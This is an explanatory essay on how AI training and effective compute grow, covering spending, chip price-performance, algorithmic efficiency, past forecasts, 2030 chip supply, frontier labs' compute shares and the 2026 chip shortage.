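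According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026, last updated in November), the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Together these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of fivefold. Measured in doublings, which can be added together, higher spending contributes 1.8 a year and cheaper computation 0.6. About three-quarters of the growth in training compute has therefore come from higher spending and a quarter from cheaper computation. Most of the extra money went on using more chips, and some on running them longer.

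The rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research that puts the gain at about threefold a year, though anything from twofold to sixfold is plausible. Which factor matters most depends on where in that range the true figure lies.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from spending | Share from cheaper calculation | Share from algorithms |
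| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 16-fold | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 6-fold | 31-fold | 36% | 12% | 52% |

Cheaper computation contributes least in every row, but it matters more for the world's supply as a whole. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. That matches annual growth of 70 percent in spending, roughly the recent rate for hyperscalers, and 49 percent in price-performance. On these figures, better price-performance accounts for about 43 percent of the growth in computing power.

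Price-performance has improved in jumps. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the average at 49 percent a year, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, is about 200 times as powerful as the P100 was in 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, which also works out to an improvement of about 49 percent a year over that longer period. These figures multiply operations by the number of bits in each, so they don't count the benefit of switching to shorter numbers, which produced much of the thousandfold gain that Dally described.

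Much of the price of an Nvidia chip is the company's profit. At a gross margin of 75 percent, a chip that costs $10,000 to produce sells for $40,000. If competition pushed the margin down to 50 percent, the chip would sell for $20,000, and performance per dollar would rise as much as it normally does in 1.7 years of chip improvements. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, without the margin an outside customer would pay. A shortage that protects Nvidia's margin therefore limits performance per dollar as well as the number of chips.

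### What forecasters expected hardware to cost

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as the industrial revolution's. She had to forecast the same three factors.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation per dollar | doubles every 2.5 years | doubles every 1.7 years |
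| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | about $500 million |
| Compute needed for the same result | halves every 2 to 3 years | halves about every 8 months |

Her hardware forecast was a little pessimistic. She expected a dollar to buy four times as much calculation after five years, and at the measured rate it would buy about seven times as much. Her spending forecast was within a factor of about two. Her largest error was in algorithms, where she expected roughly a fourfold gain over five years. A threefold gain every year would multiply to 243-fold over that period, and even the bottom of the safety report's range would give 32-fold. Her algorithmic figure applied to a hypothetical transformative model, so the comparison with today's language models isn't exact, but the chip industry is hard to blame for errors in her timetable.

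By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 175 trillion 8-bit operations a second. In older forecasts, Moravec expected cheap computers to reach 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s, and Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10 million billion calculations a second by around 2020. Moravec was about right, but the 2025 figure is less than a fiftieth of Kurzweil's. If computing power per dollar grows 49 percent a year, it will reach Kurzweil's figure in the mid-2030s. These comparisons are loose, because an 8-bit multiplication is a smaller step than most instructions and the price covers only the chips.

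### Enough chips for a training run in 2030

Bengio and colleagues conclude that chip production is unlikely to stop training runs from growing at their current rate up to 2030. They report that the industry could by then support a run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which is ten times what existing trends would require.

The margin depends on which trend you continue. Growth of 10,000-fold over the seven years from 2023 is about 3.7-fold a year. The same report says training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow 78,000-fold in seven years and use up most of the margin. The slower rate fits the years since GPT-4 better. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵, so the record grew 25-fold in a little over two years, or about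 fourfold a year.

If each H100 runs at a third of its top speed for six months, a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 38 million H100s, or newer chips of equal power. A run 100,000 times the size would need 380 million. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If that stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 900 million at the start of 2030. The smaller run, which is the one on trend, would then take 4 percent of the stock, and the larger one 42 percent. If the stock grew only 1.6-fold a year, the on-trend run would need nearly 30 percent of it.

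Money could run short before chips do. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, and if that grows 3.5-fold a year, a run in 2030 would cost $75 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 2030 run would cost almost twice what Anthropic would spend in a year at that rate. Bengio and colleagues make their projection conditional on continued investment, and they name doubts about that investment as a major reason that AI's future capabilities are uncertain.

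### How one lab can outgrow the industry

A lab's compute equals the world's compute multiplied by the lab's share of it. The safety report cites an estimate that any one AI company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data-centre AI chips. A company that moved from the bottom of that range to the top would quadruple its compute without the industry making any extra chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining a larger share of the world's AI chips, mostly by renting them. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. The rest went to other labs, smaller developers and uses such as choosing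 which videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, because Google and Meta don't say how much of their own compute their AI labs use.

In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third a year and reaches about 80 percent within five years. The world's total has since grown more slowly, 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, if the companies still quadrupled their compute each year, their share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in a little over three years.

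After that, the labs have hardly anybody left to outbid and can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year while price-performance improved by 49 percent a year, total spending on AI hardware and data centres would have to grow 2.7-fold annually. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 percent of world output, and two years of such growth would take it to about $7 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

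Between 2024 and 2026, other buyers bore some of the chip shortage, which partly protected the leading AI labs from the limits on chip production. Those limits will affect the labs much more once other buyers have little left to give up. A lab can still make a training run five times as large by giving it 10 percent of its chips instead of 2 percent, but it can make that change only once.

### Anthropic's case for algorithms

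Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who helped publish the scaling laws in 2020 and are now at Anthropic, both argued in December 2026 that outsiders overrate compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of what xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4 a year earlier. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

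McCandlish said that some of the models used considerably less, and that AI could speed up progress further by taking over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grew. He acknowledged that publishing the figures could hurt Anthropic competitively, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also used them to argue for Anthropic's position that regulation should start at 10²⁵ operations, since a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss capable models. The figures make Anthropic look good, as it believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but they are specific enough that publishing false ones would be risky.

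The word "most" allows for exceptions, so the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more compute, as a reply to backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. According to the same discussion, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as coding. That rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had moved compute to reinforcement learning and counted only the earlier stage.

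Independent estimates also suggest fast progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on one common scale to compare models that had never been run on the same tests. It then compares the compute needed to reach a given score in different years, and estimates that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three lower estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

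At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI is a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the model known to have reached each level of ability with the fewest training operations. Catching up is easier than leading, because a later developer knows what is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The smaller model's total leaves out the operations spent on the larger one. The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve if their developers had no new chips.

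Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because some of the gain comes from better training data, which isn't really an algorithm. Producing good data can also take a lot of compute. Labs now have models write practice problems and solutions, check the answers, and train on the ones that pass.

### Experiments need chips too

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. One H100 running at a third of its top speed would take about 9,600 years to finish it, but Anthropic had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025, which together could finish it in three and a half days. Anthropic must therefore want its chips mainly for serving customers and finding out which ideas work, rather than for training final models. Bengio and colleagues say that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development.

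This is the main reply to the argument from algorithms. A researcher with a promising idea has to train models with and without it, often at several sizes, because some improvements disappear in larger models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to describe how people and chips combine:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

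If AI made a lab's researchers ten times as productive, progress would be 3.5 times as fast with the same number of chips, and ten times as fast with ten times as many. The exponents in the formula behind these figures are a judgement, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

Tadepalli was responding to a study of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR found that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026), and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that more productive researchers have more ideas to test, so their lab would buy more research compute to match. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share below half. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment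 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers.

Google DeepMind gives more weight to compute in explaining its own progress. According to the news site Decrypt, in October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up from using AI in its research, and credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Each company's explanation suits its position. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, while Anthropic has had to compete with less compute than OpenAI.

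Both explanations could be right, since advances in algorithms and growth in compute reinforce each other. If labs had never increased their spending on training runs, with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year instead of 16-fold, a little over half as many doublings. But algorithms would hardly have kept improving threefold a year if labs had also frozen their budgets for experiments. The identity treats its three factors as independent, so it understates how much a long halt in buying chips would have slowed the growth of effective compute.

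### The shortage as a test

The 2026 shortage should show what happens when chip supply holds labs back. It is an imperfect test because the world's AI compute kept growing. Labs got less growth than they wanted, but nobody had to work with fewer chips than before.

Rental prices show how tight supply became. The price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the five months to May, according to Epoch AI, although the rent for an old chip normally falls as better ones arrive. If rents had followed the long-run trend in price-performance, they would have fallen by about 15 percent, so they were roughly 50 percent above that trend. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Even if the part of Colossus 2 provided as much compute again,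 Anthropic would be paying $25,000 a year for each H100's worth, about what it cost to buy an H100 in 2025. The rent also covers power, buildings and networking, and Epoch AI suspects that it includes a large premium.

People who use AI felt the shortage most directly. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that developers complained of usage limits and blocked third-party tools, which looked to them like a lack of compute. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, an unsigned article, says that Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, admitted to passing up opportunities for lack of compute. OpenAI also closed its video generator, Sora. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) treats the high cost of serving video as a limit on its growth, though OpenAI may have had other reasons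 for closing Sora.

The number of users a chip can serve depends heavily on what they ask for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how fast all the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce text if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model.

| Tokens the model reads for every 1,000 it writes | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens a second) |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
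| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A model has to process all the text it is given, then reread stored data about that text for each token it writes. Requests that are 16 times as long therefore cut output 40-fold. Epoch AI put world demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so there were plenty of chips for short questions but perhaps not for AI agents, which read long files and keep a record of their own work. It estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, though the demand figure is rough because it combines large and small models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* later found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than compute itself but less than half the estimated growth in demand.

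Epoch AI expected prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users wouldn't necessarily have worse AI than before, since small models match what the best ones could do a short time earlier.

The effect of chip supply on research experiments is harder to see. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. With demand that high, every chip a lab kept for experiments cost it sales, so researchers had to compete with customers for chips as well as with each other. Yet METR found that Anthropic's research was speeding up that year. Either the company protected its researchers' share of chips, or better tools made up for what they lost. Labs rarely publish enough to tell which. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things that the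 public should be able to follow, one of which was how labs divide their compute.

**Training.** Models kept improving at about the same rate. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in Epoch AI's data for November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The gain of 12 points in ten months matches the existing trend almost exactly.

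The earlier record also suggests a loose link between chip supply and progress. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Over the same period, progress on the index sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Chips take time to have an effect, so some of the progress in 2024 and 2025 probably came from chips that labs bought in 2023. Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which shifted part of the demand for compute from training to serving users.

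The shortage may still have slowed AI progress somewhat. Demand for TSMC's most advanced chips may have exceeded supply by about 40 percent. Suppose the labs had had that much more compute throughout 2026. If effective compute grows 16-fold a year, 40 percent more equals about six weeks of progress. By Tadepalli's formula, the extra research compute would also have made algorithmic progress 16 percent faster, and the labs would have ended the year about ten weeks ahead of where they were. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the labs would have used many of the extra chips to serve waiting customers.
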